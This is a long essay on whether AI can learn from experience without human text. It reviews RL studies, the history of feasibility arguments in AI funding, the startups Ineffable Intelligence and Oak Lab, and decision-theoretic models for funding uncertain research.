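- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and could build expressions with unfamiliar structures.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended a model's ability to chain problems together from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had first imitated two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill.
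- *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on individual mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, while accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning (RL) is "not merely reranking" answers the original model could already produce. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, RL succeeds only if the original model already gives reasonable probability to the desired answers.

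Some of the disagreement may be about timing. Tang and colleagues measured pass@1024 during training and found that it rose and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. In their account, RL first uncovers ways of reasoning that the model rarely used, then makes it use them reliably. Yue and colleagues studied smaller models and left open whether much more RL would change their result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that most of the early gain came from better formatting, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored format.

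Pass@k can't settle what counts as a new ability, because with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could likewise have produced every game it later played by chance. But no practical number of random games would have included one good enough to beat a champion, whereas 64 or 256 attempts are often enough to find what RL brings out in a language model. Judged by the number of attempts needed, RL has added far less to language models than it did to a random network in Go. The puzzle experiment shows that RL can add more when something guides it through the early failures.

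### Learning without human text

Starting with RL in ordinary language looks hopeless. Han and colleagues want to replace pretraining on text with learning from reward, but they accept that doing so directly in natural language is infeasible because the model must choose from about 40,000 tokens at every step. By the combination-lock formula, finding one particular ten-token sentence would take about 40,000^10, or 10^46, random attempts, which is 100,000 times the number of operations in the evolution anchor. Many sentences can express the same answer, which reduces the number of attempts needed, but meaningless strings still vastly outnumber them.

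They propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols. With ten symbols instead of 40,000, the same search would take 10^10 attempts, and a curriculum could start with shorter sequences. The system would first learn general habits of reasoning, then apply them to a growing vocabulary and eventually to language. It would keep its knowledge in a separate memory and reason over a small amount of text at a time, so that it couldn't rely on accidental patterns in a long passage.

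They support the proposal by showing how poorly existing models applied their skills to unfamiliar programming languages. They chose two esoteric languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes, and gave models the full rules and some examples. The tasks, such as sorting five items or printing a two-letter word, would be easy in Python. Six models averaged 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive RL training for reasoning, did much better than the rest but sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time.

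The tests show a real weakness in the models of 2024 but give no evidence that a system trained with RL from the start would do better. The success of o1 suggests that RL after pretraining was already reducing the weakness.

An experiment in Go bears more directly on the proposal, and on Kurenkov's claim that a program could start with human games and lose nothing. On a small 9×9 board, Han and colleagues trained one agent from scratch and had others imitate strong human players before RL. During RL, the agents that had started with imitation were penalized for departing from what they had learned, as is common with language models. The agent trained from scratch won 66% of its games against an opponent with a mild penalty, and 92% against one with a stricter penalty.

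Imitation therefore held these agents back, mainly because the penalty kept them close to the play they had imitated. The researchers say that both approaches could lead to equally good play with no penalty and unlimited training. In StarCraft II, however, a similar penalty helped AlphaStar. Human examples may be most restrictive in tasks that an agent could explore well without them. Han and his co-authors reply that language models usually need the penalty, because without it the models learn to produce nonsense that earns a high reward.

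Nobody in that project trained a language model from scratch by RL. The full comparison was too difficult, so the researchers used a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters for their follow-up experiment with language models.

Other researchers have kept the usual training method, predicting the next symbol, but replaced the human text. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu, Felix Li and Percy Liang pretrained small networks on artificial tasks and then taught them six practical ones. The best artificial task provided about 67% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. Even a simple task, copying a string while leaving out repeated symbols, provided 65%. In 2025, Peter Bloem used sequences generated by random computation. Networks trained on them could pick up patterns in unfamiliar data without further training, and they later learned real data faster.

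These results suggest that a network can acquire some useful habits, such as copying and keeping track of earlier symbols, from data with no human content. Wu's networks had only about 60 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's. More importantly, they still had to learn English from English text. This work may offer a better starting point for learning from scratch, but random computation contains no facts about the world and no goals, so the work does not show that the rest of that learning is possible.

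A third approach is to let agents invent a language because they need one. In a typical experiment, published by Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni in 2017, one network saw two pictures and sent a single symbol to another network, which had to choose the right picture. Both networks earned a reward if the choice was correct. They soon succeeded almost every time, using at most 100 different symbols. But the part of the system that processed the pictures had already been trained on photographs labelled by people. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni later found that agents trained in such a game could play it successfully with images of random noise, so their symbols probably didn't mean anything like "dog" or "chair".

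Invented languages can still carry some useful structure. Shunyu Yao and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretraining on 2 million tokens of messages between agents improved later learning of ten human languages when there was little text to learn from, lowering perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by an average of 24.6%. But these agents are far from being able to discuss their plans or teach each other. The games reward them only for identifying a picture, so once they can do that, the reward does not encourage them to develop anything like grammar or argument.

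### A shortcut or a ceiling

Meanwhile, systems that start with human text have improved very quickly, including on tests designed to make memorised knowledge less useful. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the test. It isn't possible to tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from human text and how much from RL. But a poor result in an unfamiliar setting can clearly be out of date within months, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the esoteric-language tests.

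One reading of this record is that human data makes learning from scratch unnecessary, because people have already written down much of what a general intelligence would need to know, and a model trained on that text can use RL to learn the rest. Han and his co-authors, like Silver and Sutton, read it differently. In their view, human data quickly brings a system to roughly the level of the people who wrote the text, but limits further progress by tying the system to their ways of thinking and making better ones harder to find.

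The present evidence fits both readings. A supporter of the first can treat the narrow gains that Yue and colleagues found as a sign that the models needed more or better RL, and Sun and colleagues give an example of better RL succeeding. A supporter of the second can answer that even a score near 100% on the AIME is no evidence against a ceiling, because people wrote the problems and know how to solve them.

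A direct comparison could distinguish the two readings. Researchers would train two systems with the same kind of network, environments and total computation, including pretraining. One would start from human text and the other from random settings or synthetic tasks, and neither would be penalised for departing from human behaviour. Both would then practise in a newly invented formal language, on problems of widely varying difficulty. If the system without human text started behind, overtook the other and kept improving after the other had stopped, that would be strong evidence that human text imposes a ceiling. If the text-trained system stayed ahead, or both ended at the same level, human text would have saved effort without limiting the result, at least up to the amount of training tested.

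A crossover of this kind has already happened in Go, where AlphaGo Zero overtook a network that had only imitated people. The comparison isn't yet possible in language at any useful scale, because systems that learn without human text are still too weak. A cheaper experiment would remove all traces of one proof technique from a model's pretraining text, then use RL to see whether the model rediscovered it. If the model repeatedly failed despite plenty of training on problems that the technique would solve, that would support the "rigid upper bound" that Tang and colleagues describe. But it would not show that a system trained from scratch could find the technique.

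## How feasibility arguments have steered research funding

Funders usually have to choose between approaches before anyone can run a decisive comparison. In AI, they have often had little to go on except an argument that some method couldn't work or would cost too much. Several of those arguments are now old enough to check. The famous cases are useful for showing how much an argument had established when someone acted on it. We can't use them to estimate how often sceptics are right, because people mostly remember the arguments that caused trouble.

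### *Perceptrons* and neural networks

The perceptron, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, was an early neural network for classifying pictures. Each of its detectors took input from part of the picture. The machine multiplied each detector's output by an adjustable weight, added the results, and produced a "yes" if the total passed a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such a machine could not answer some simple questions if each detector covered only a few points. For instance, it could determine whether the number of black points was odd only if at least one detector covered every point in the picture.

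The smallest case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and one detector for each. The machine should say "yes" when exactly one input is on, and it does say "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so the threshold t can't be negative. Each input alone must produce a "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. Their sum is then also greater than t, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on, no matter how it is trained.

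A perceptron with an extra layer can compute exclusive-or. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third subtracts the second signal from the first. But in 1969 nobody had a good general way to train the middle layers. Minsky and Papert had no proof that deeper networks would fail too, but their intuition was that the extension was "sterile". They called checking this intuition an important research problem.

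*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, questions the usual story that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) ended funding for neural networks until the 1980s. By the mid-1960s, groups at Stanford and the nearby research institute SRI had already turned to other work, partly because they couldn't train networks with several layers. Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, was becoming the established approach, with Minsky among its leaders. Olazaran argues that this rise explains why people came to read the book as proof that neural networks had to be abandoned. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had written it partly because they thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. The book probably did shift some funding, but most of the money was already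 moving away from neural networks.

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains the middle layers by working out how much each weight contributed to the error. Networks trained this way now dominate AI. Even without the sceptics, steady funding between 1969 and 1986 might not have achieved much, because computers were so slow. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won many researchers over to neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. At 10 million operations per second, a fair speed for the best computers of 1969, that would have taken roughly 1,500 years.

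### The Lighthill report

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He saw some value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the work that was supposed to connect them, such as building general-purpose robots. He argued that one general cause of the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows, as it does with the combination lock. Programs avoided this only when people gave them knowledge of the particular problem. His argument, like the sceptical version of the timescale argument, was about how much computation is needed.

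Chess, one of Lighthill's examples, shows the limits of his argument. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining 35^10, or about 3 × 10^15, positions. Alpha-beta pruning, which programmers already knew in 1973, skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. In the best case, it reduces the number to about 2 × 35^5, or 10^8. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. At that speed, the full search would take about five months and the pruned search about half a second. Lighthill was right that the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, but we can't infer from this how deep a program must search to play well, or how much of the search it can avoid.

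Support for AI in Britain fell sharply after the report, although work continued at a few universities. The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), found that the council had given initial direction to the apparently independent review. He traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. The argument from combinatorial explosion may therefore have mainly justified a decision that the people involved already favoured. Nobody had refuted Lighthill by 1983, when the government included AI in the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing effort, largely because it feared Japanese competition.

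### Approaches that deserved to stop

Sceptics have also been right, including in one case about learning from scratch. In 1958, Richard Friedberg of IBM described a system that learned to write programs by trial and error. It began with random instructions, changed them a little at a time, and preferred instructions that had often appeared in successful programs. The tasks were tiny, such as copying a single bit from one place to another. Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the system took about a thousand times longer than picking whole programs at random. Even with several improvements, including a few helpful instructions to start from, it only came close to matching random selection. A small change to a program usually had either no effect on its success or a very large one, so the system could not improve gradually.

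Minsky's objection ruled out Friedberg's scheme, which never led to a useful system, but it did not rule out evolving programs in general. Other researchers later did so by representing programs differently and using far more computation. In 2020, for example, Google's AutoML-Zero project evolved simple learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in machine translation. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that translation programs, which relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and had no prospect of improving soon. The committee also recommended continued support for basic research on language, but most federal funding for machine translation then stopped. Rule-based systems found some uses, but good machine translation came decades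 later, from systems that learned from large collections of translated text. More funding for the 1966 programs would probably not have produced it sooner.

Both judgements were narrower than the ones about neural networks and general-purpose AI, and easier to test because neither required guessing what a better version of the method might do. Minsky compared Friedberg's system with random choice, and the committee compared the programs with human translators.

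### The 2018 critiques of deep reinforcement learning

In February 2018 Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, made a similar comparison in a blog post called *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Deep RL, which uses neural networks with several layers, had become famous through Atari games and Go. Irpan pointed out that one of the best Atari methods needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach typical human scores on games that most people pick up within minutes. On a simple pendulum task, three out of ten training runs failed even though they differed only in their random starting numbers, and by the field's standards this counted as working. He also wrote that other methods often did better when only final performance mattered. When people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least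 70% of the time.

The same year, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht found that a simple random search could match deep RL on standard simulated walking tasks. Like Irpan's examples, this was good evidence about the methods and tests of the time, but it didn't show that the whole approach was limited. Irpan put "yet" in his title for that reason. He suggested several ways forward, including better built-in knowledge, learned models of the environment, and using RL only to finish training a system that had first learned another way.

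No major funding decision seems to have followed directly from these critiques, but OpenAI soon made one on similar grounds. In 2021 its cofounder Wojciech Zaremba said that the company had closed its robotics team, which had expected to get very far with RL and self-generated data but was held back by a lack of data. OpenAI put its effort into language models, where it later used RL as the finishing step that Irpan had described. Someone who read the critiques as a reason to avoid learning from scratch for a few years would have done well. A laboratory that gave up RL altogether would have lost expertise that soon became valuable, and even Kurenkov did not recommend that in his essays.

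Irpan has since moved his forecasts for general AI to earlier dates, in 2020 and again in 2024. He did so mainly because of progress in language models and other large pretrained systems, so his new forecasts give little support to the case for training without human data.

### *The Bitter Lesson* as an induction

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton draws a general rule from cases like these. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built what people knew about the problem into their systems. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, general methods that improve as computation gets cheaper. His chess example contradicts Lighthill, who expected programs to rely on human knowledge to keep search manageable.

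The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed the structure that lets successful vision networks recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, and people labelled the pictures those networks learned from. Deep Blue also relied partly on human knowledge, since its programmers wrote thousands of features into how it evaluated positions and chess masters helped prepare its openings.

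A more serious problem for funders is that Sutton chose his cases after the winners were known. Friedberg's method was about as general as a method can be, yet extra computation improved it little. The history supports preferring methods that improve with computation, but researchers have to test whether a new method does. Sutton also doesn't say how long a general method will take to win. If it will take 30 years, a laboratory with money for five may reasonably build human knowledge into its systems.

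It isn't clear whether language models support the lesson or count against it. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton said that they are both a positive and a negative example. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on human text and will eventually be held back by it. The growth in computation has already happened, but the limit from human text is still a forecast. Sutton also said that prior knowledge and learning have come to conflict in practice but need not in principle. This view is closer to Kurenkov's than the essay's reputation suggests.

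### The "era of experience"

Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, turned that forecast into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that this data can't contain valuable new discoveries. They propose agents that would learn from streams of their own experience lasting months or years. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a person's resting heart rate or a material's strength, rather than from human judges' opinions of answers, which many systems now rely on. The agents would also plan using a model of their actions' effects.

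Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and RL then generated 100 million more. This shows that experience can come to outnumber human data a thousand to one, but not that the first 100,000 proofs were unnecessary. Silver and Sutton's proposal allows for such a start, since they predict only that experience will become the main source of improvement. In 2026 each was running a company based on these ideas, and the two companies have taken quite different approaches.

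### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the larger bet and takes the stricter approach. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that would start with elementary motor skills and go on to rediscover language, science and mathematics, without pretraining or human data. According to Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, the company's agents are to learn by acting in simulated worlds.

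The entrepreneur Geordie Rose registered the London company Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025, and David Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major investment), according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. The round valued the company at $5.1 billion. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* lists Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI among the backers. Google and Nvidia also supply the company's computing. In June it chose Google Cloud to run its training on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

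In September six people joined Silver as cofounders. Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh came from Google DeepMind, Alexandre Laterre had run research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham came from Flying Fish, one of Ineffable's first investors. Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL, will run reinforcement learning. He, Apps and Czarnecki worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so the company's leaders know first-hand how badly an agent can perform without human data.

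The investors' published reasons are familiar. Huang and Lin credit training without human games with raising AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000, but the network design changed at the same time and could account for much of the gain. The venture firm EQT Ventures argues from evolution, which had no intelligence to imitate but produced minds that do mathematics on about 20 watts. This hopeful version of the timescale argument confuses the two loops. A finished brain uses about 20 watts, but Cotra estimates that evolving it took 10^41 FLOP.

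Even if a dollar now buys 10^18 FLOP, ten times as much as in 2020, spending the whole $1.1 billion on computation would provide about 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousand human lifetimes on Cotra's figures, but a hundred trillion times less than the evolution anchor. The bet therefore makes sense only if engineers can reach general intelligence without repeating nearly all of the computation that evolution required.

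### Oak Lab

Sutton founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, an AI company started by the games programmer John Carmack. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that Oak Lab is based in Toronto, and that Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

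Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep correcting. For this reason, Sutton calls training on synthetic data, which people generate by computer to supplement human text, "a big mistake". A program that generates data describes a small world, and it will be wrong about things like friction, worn motors and what other people are thinking. Javed objects that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, engineers would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it.

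The Sequoia interviewers replied that some self-driving cars had trained mainly in simulation and then adapted to real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and keep correcting them. He accepts simulation, but wants the agent to build the simulator from its own experience and repair it when it turns out to be wrong. Sutton made the broader claim that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. MuZero does this, and Sutton half conceded the point by calling his own claim strange. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

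Continual learning runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network already knew. Training typically uses a single step size, the α in the noughts-and-crosses formula, or sets it by a fixed rule. Oak Lab's remedy, as Sutton describes it, is to give every weight its own α and learn its value. Most weights would then hardly change in response to a new example, which protects old knowledge. Sutton also proposes continually adding units with random weights so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn.

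Oak Lab has published one early result. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes a test in which NetworkIDBD, a method with individual step sizes, found the real pattern in a noisy stream of data, while standard training also learned the noise. This is evidence about one component and is very far from general intelligence. The company's eventual goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Javed accepts that this is impossible with present hardware, since storing the parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts by itself. Sutton expects a hundredfold improvement in five to ten years, but at his assumed rate of one doubling every 18 months, that would take the full ten years, and five years would bring only a tenfold improvement.

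### Two different bets

Both companies want agents that learn from experience, but they disagree about where the experience should come from. Ineffable's simulated worlds can easily supply the large amounts of practice behind nearly all of RL's successes in games, but these worlds have the weakness Sutton describes. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but in a simulator it would be deriving the laws the programmers had built in.

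Oak Lab avoids this problem by giving up fast practice, and plans to learn without storing or replaying data. OpenAI Five had about 45,000 years of practice at Dota 2, while an agent learning in real time gets one year of experience per year. Unless many copies can pool what they learn, Oak Lab needs an enormous gain in learning efficiency. The robot that learned to walk in an hour suggests large gains are possible for simple skills, though it reused stored experience.

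They also differ over human data, which Ineffable excludes. Javed accepts "as much pre-training as we want", as long as the system keeps learning afterwards, and he would like agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. Oak Lab is therefore only partly a bet on learning from scratch, and its success might be little evidence of whether Ineffable's stricter plan can work. If Ineffable failed because its worlds were too simple, that would match what Sutton expected.

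Ineffable had no product when Constantin wrote in September, and it doesn't appear to have published any research results by early October 2026. The size of its funding is poor evidence that the plan will work, because investors can make a good bet on something they expect to fail. If success would make the company worth a trillion dollars, an investment at a valuation of $5.1 billion breaks even with about a 0.5% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares that later investors would take. Huang and Lin themselves call the timeline uncertain and the bet "genuinely contrarian". Google and Nvidia have another reason to invest, since part of the money can return to them as payment for computing.

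As far as anyone has disclosed, investors had no private result from a working superlearner. They had Silver's record, the history of Go and the argument from evolution, all already public, so treating their investment as further evidence would count the same facts twice. Ineffable is also not unusual in raising money so early. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new AI research companies that had raised a combined $23 billion within two years, fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial offering. Investors were funding many different ideas about what should follow today's models without knowing which would work, just as funders in the 1960s were turning away from neural networks without having learned that they couldn't work.

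## How an inconclusive argument should enter a research decision

A laboratory can decide whether to fund research on learning from scratch without settling whether the method can reach general intelligence. An argument from evolution affects that decision mainly by changing the estimated probability of success. If the argument lowers the estimate from 30% to 15% and the work is worth funding at either figure, the argument does not change the decision, even if it is a good one.

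### Working on an idea without believing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a scientific idea as true and pursuing it, which means spending time developing and testing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that reasoning too weak to justify acceptance can still justify pursuit. An analogy, for example, is poor evidence that a theory is true but can be a good reason to investigate it. By this standard, the history of evolution is a respectable reason to study learning from scratch, even for someone who expects it to fail.

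An idea can deserve some work without deserving much money. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote a short note on this in 1879, which Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads as an economic model of how to choose research projects. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce observes that as information on a subject becomes fuller and more exact, each further improvement adds less value and costs more than the last. For some subjects, getting any information at all may cost more than it is worth.

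Peirce also explains which information to gather. *The Evaluation of Exactitude* gives the example of a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor measured part of the distance with extreme precision, at great expense, and took the rest from a driver's guess. The precision was wasted because the total could be no more accurate than the guess.

The timescale argument has the same structure. It multiplies the computation evolution used by the share a learning system would have to repeat. That share is far more uncertain than the worm count behind the evolution anchor, so a better count would barely improve the answer. The money would be much better spent on experiments that test how much of evolution's computation a learning system can skip.

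### The point where the choice changes

Suppose success would be worth 100 units of money to a laboratory. A pilot project costs 1, and the full programme after it costs another 20. The programme succeeds if the approach is feasible and produces nothing otherwise. The pilot gives a good result with probability 0.8 if the approach is feasible and 0.1 if it isn't. Before the pilot, the laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that the approach is feasible.

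If the laboratory commits to both stages at the outset, it spends 21 for a 5% chance of 100, so it expects to lose 16:

0.05 × 100 − 21 = −16

Staged funding means paying for the pilot and running the programme only if the pilot succeeds. Of a thousand such projects, 50 would be feasible, and 40 of those would have a successful pilot. Of the 950 that are not feasible, 95 would also have a successful pilot. The thousand pilots would cost 1,000 and the 135 programmes that follow would cost 2,700, while the 40 feasible programmes would bring in 4,000. The profit would be 300, or 0.3 per project.

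For any starting probability p, the expected value of staged funding is

100 × 0.8p − 20 × [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] − 1 = 66p − 3

This is positive when p is above about 4.5%. Below that, the laboratory should do nothing. Above about 53%, the pilot no longer affects the decision, because even after a bad result the programme would have at least a 20% chance of success, which is enough to justify its cost.

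*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies searches in which people may take an option without inspecting it first. If the laboratory could skip the pilot, it would save 1, and it should skip it at any probability above 50%. At 5%, skipping the pilot would still lose 15.

If a laboratory starts with a 10% estimate of success, the timescale argument changes its decision only by dividing the odds of success by more than about 2.3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this laboratory starts at 1 to 9. If the argument halves the odds to 1 to 18, the probability falls to 5.3%, and the pilot is still worth funding. If it divides them by three, to 1 to 27, the probability falls to 3.6%, and the laboratory should not fund the pilot.

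The factor by which the odds should change depends on how much better the evidence fits one view than the other. Suppose the probability that evolution would be about as slow as it was is 0.9 if learning from scratch is infeasible for engineers, and 0.6 if it is feasible. The odds of feasibility should then fall by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which lowers a 10% probability to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, but the 0.6 shouldn't be replaced by a very low number, because evolution wasted so much computation that a slow history would be unsurprising even if engineers could succeed with far less.

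A laboratory's initial estimate of the chance of success matters as much as the evolutionary argument. If the estimate is 1%, the pilot is a bad investment even without the argument. If it is 40%, dividing the odds by three lowers it to 18%, and the pilot is still a good investment.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some sceptics would say that their argument does much more than divide the odds by three, because it shows that success is impossible. But that conclusion is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. They were writing about the risk of catastrophes, but it applies equally to the chance that research succeeds:

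P(success) = P(success | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(success | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the report is flawed.

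The sceptical argument needs three premises: that evolution used about 10^41 FLOP, that a learner must repeat most of it, and that nobody can afford to do so. If each premise has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is about a 51% chance that all three are right. Suppose success is impossible in that case and has a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance of success is then 0.49 × 10%, or 4.9%, which is still just high enough to make the pilot worth funding. If each premise had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of success would be 2.7%, which is too low to justify funding the pilot.

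A possible flaw in the argument against a project doesn't always make the project worth pursuing. An extra one-in-a-million chance matters when a billion lives are at stake, as Ord and colleagues point out, but it would add almost nothing to the value of a programme worth 100. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, so the researcher has to judge how likely success would be without the argument. This is often the hardest number to estimate.

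Ord and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into calculations, models and theories. Calculation errors are common even in careful work, such as the count of atoms in this debate that came out ten billion times too high. Models can leave out something important. Physicists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Theories can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know that radioactivity produces additional heat.

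The weakest part of the timescale argument is its model, which uses evolution's work to measure the engineers' task.

Another of their cases involves the same selection effect that complicates the argument from evolution. A safety analysis for a particle collider in the United States relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed planets or stars. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low, so the conclusion of the safety analysis held despite the flaw in its argument.

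### When to start a long computation

If a project needs a very large amount of computation, researchers also have to decide when to start it. Computers keep improving, so a long enough calculation will finish sooner if it starts later on a better machine. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, calculates how long a computation must be for this to hold. The paper is playful in tone, but its mathematics is sound.

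Suppose that the speed a fixed budget can buy doubles every d years, and that a run would take N years on today's machine. If the laboratory waits s years and then buys a machine, the run finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/d) years

A short wait delays the start of a run, but the run then takes less time on faster hardware. The time saved is greater than the delay when N, the time the run would take today, is more than d divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44d, where d is the doubling time of computing speed. For the 18-month doubling time that the astronomers assumed, the threshold is 26 months. A run that would take 41.2 months today would finish about three months earlier if the laboratory waited a year.

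The best waiting time for a run above the threshold is

1.44d × ln(N / 1.44d)

After that wait, the run takes 1.44d years, whatever its original length. A run below the threshold finishes soonest if it starts now. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, so waiting for faster machines would have finished the job sooner only if computing speed was doubling in less than about seven months.

Suppose a laboratory has a machine that performs 10^27 FLOP per year and computing speed doubles every two years. A run of 10^41 FLOP would take 10^14 years on that machine. The laboratory would finish soonest by waiting about 90 years and then doing the run on a newer machine in just under three. This plan is not a realistic forecast. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same calculation, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. The energy needed for such a run suggests that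 it would fail well before the 90 years were up.

Starting the run now would clearly be foolish, but that is not a reason to delay research. If a small project found a way to do the same job with a tenth of the computation, the earliest possible finishing date would come 6.6 years sooner. Chips will improve without this laboratory's help, but someone has to do the research to find a better method for learning from scratch. The more computation the run needs, the stronger the reason to look for ways to reduce it, provided that a small experiment can find them.

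The calculation accounts only for the finishing date and assumes that the laboratory buys its machine once. If the laboratory can move a half-finished run to newer machines, or learn something useful from the first few months, it may have good reason to start earlier.

### Dividing people between approaches

A research community can try several approaches at once, so the best choice for one person is not necessarily the best choice for everyone in it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the example of a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either use X-ray images or guess at the structure and build models. They agree that X-rays give each chemist the better chance of success, so they all use X-rays, and they have still not found the structure.

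In his simplest model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the best chance the method could ever have, and k measures how quickly it responds to additional people. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods can succeed. With N people in total and the same k for both methods, the community should divide its people whenever

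ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Suppose there are 100 researchers, one method has a maximum chance of 50% and the other 5%, and k is 0.05. The left side is 2.3 and the right side is 5, so the community should divide. The best split is 73 people on the stronger method and 27 on the weaker one. This split gives a 52.4% chance of success, compared with 49.7% if everyone works on the stronger method, because the last 27 people would add very little to the stronger method. If k were 0.02, the right side would fall to 2, and everyone should work on the stronger method.

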